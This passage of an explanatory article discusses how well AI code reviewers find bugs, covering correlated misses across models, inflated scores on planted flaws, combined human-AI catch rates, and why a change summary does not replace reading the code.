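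When a model missed a flaw, about two-thirds of the time it had flagged a file involved in the flaw but described a different problem. A human reviewer who investigated only that problem could dismiss the warning and approve the change. All eight models missed the same 23 flaws, far more than if their mistakes had been independent, so adding more AI reviewers has limited value.

Tests with planted flaws can make AI reviewers look better than they are. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), when models correctly rejected benchmark programs with a planted flaw, they identified the flaw 99.5% of the time. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) used a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flaws found with the share of reports that are correct. The score was 0.847 on planted flaws and 0.066 on real ones. It was also 15 times as high on small changes as on large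 ones.

AI reviewers are improving quickly. The best model's detection rate on the known bugs rose from 47.7% in February 2026 to 71.9% in July, and newer models have come out since. In March, *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) reported that models caught only 15 to 31% of the issues human reviewers had raised, but those issues included more than bugs, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

People and AI reviewers may catch more bugs together. Yang and colleagues estimate that human reviewers and the best agent would jointly catch 82.1% of the known bugs. People had caught half of the bugs in the test before the code was merged, and the agent caught 64.2% of the other half, which gives 50% + 0.5 × 64.2% = 82.1%. This assumes that people would review as carefully with an AI reviewer as they did without one. If they relied on the agent to find the bugs, the total could be lower.

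### Why a summary does not replace understanding

An AI model can also summarise a large change, which can help the human reviewer find the important parts. But a reviewer who approves the change based on the summary is trusting the model's interpretation of the code, which can be wrong in the same way as the author's. In one test by Yang and colleagues, every model accepted a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the description of the change both stated what the condition was supposed to do. A summary based on the same statements would probably repeat the mistake.

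Even an accurate summary omits details, and the flaw may be in one of them. "Adds free delivery for large orders" is a fair summary of the delivery-fee change whether the code uses `>` or `>=`. A more detailed summary would mention whether an order of exactly 50 qualifies, but one that covered every such detail of a 500-line change would take a long time to read, and the reviewer would still have to check it against the code.

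The students in White and colleagues' experiment scored no better on their quizzes when they could ask an AI about the code. Reviewers who read a summary can test their understanding by choosing an input, such as an order of exactly 50, predicting from the code what will happen, and then running the code to check.
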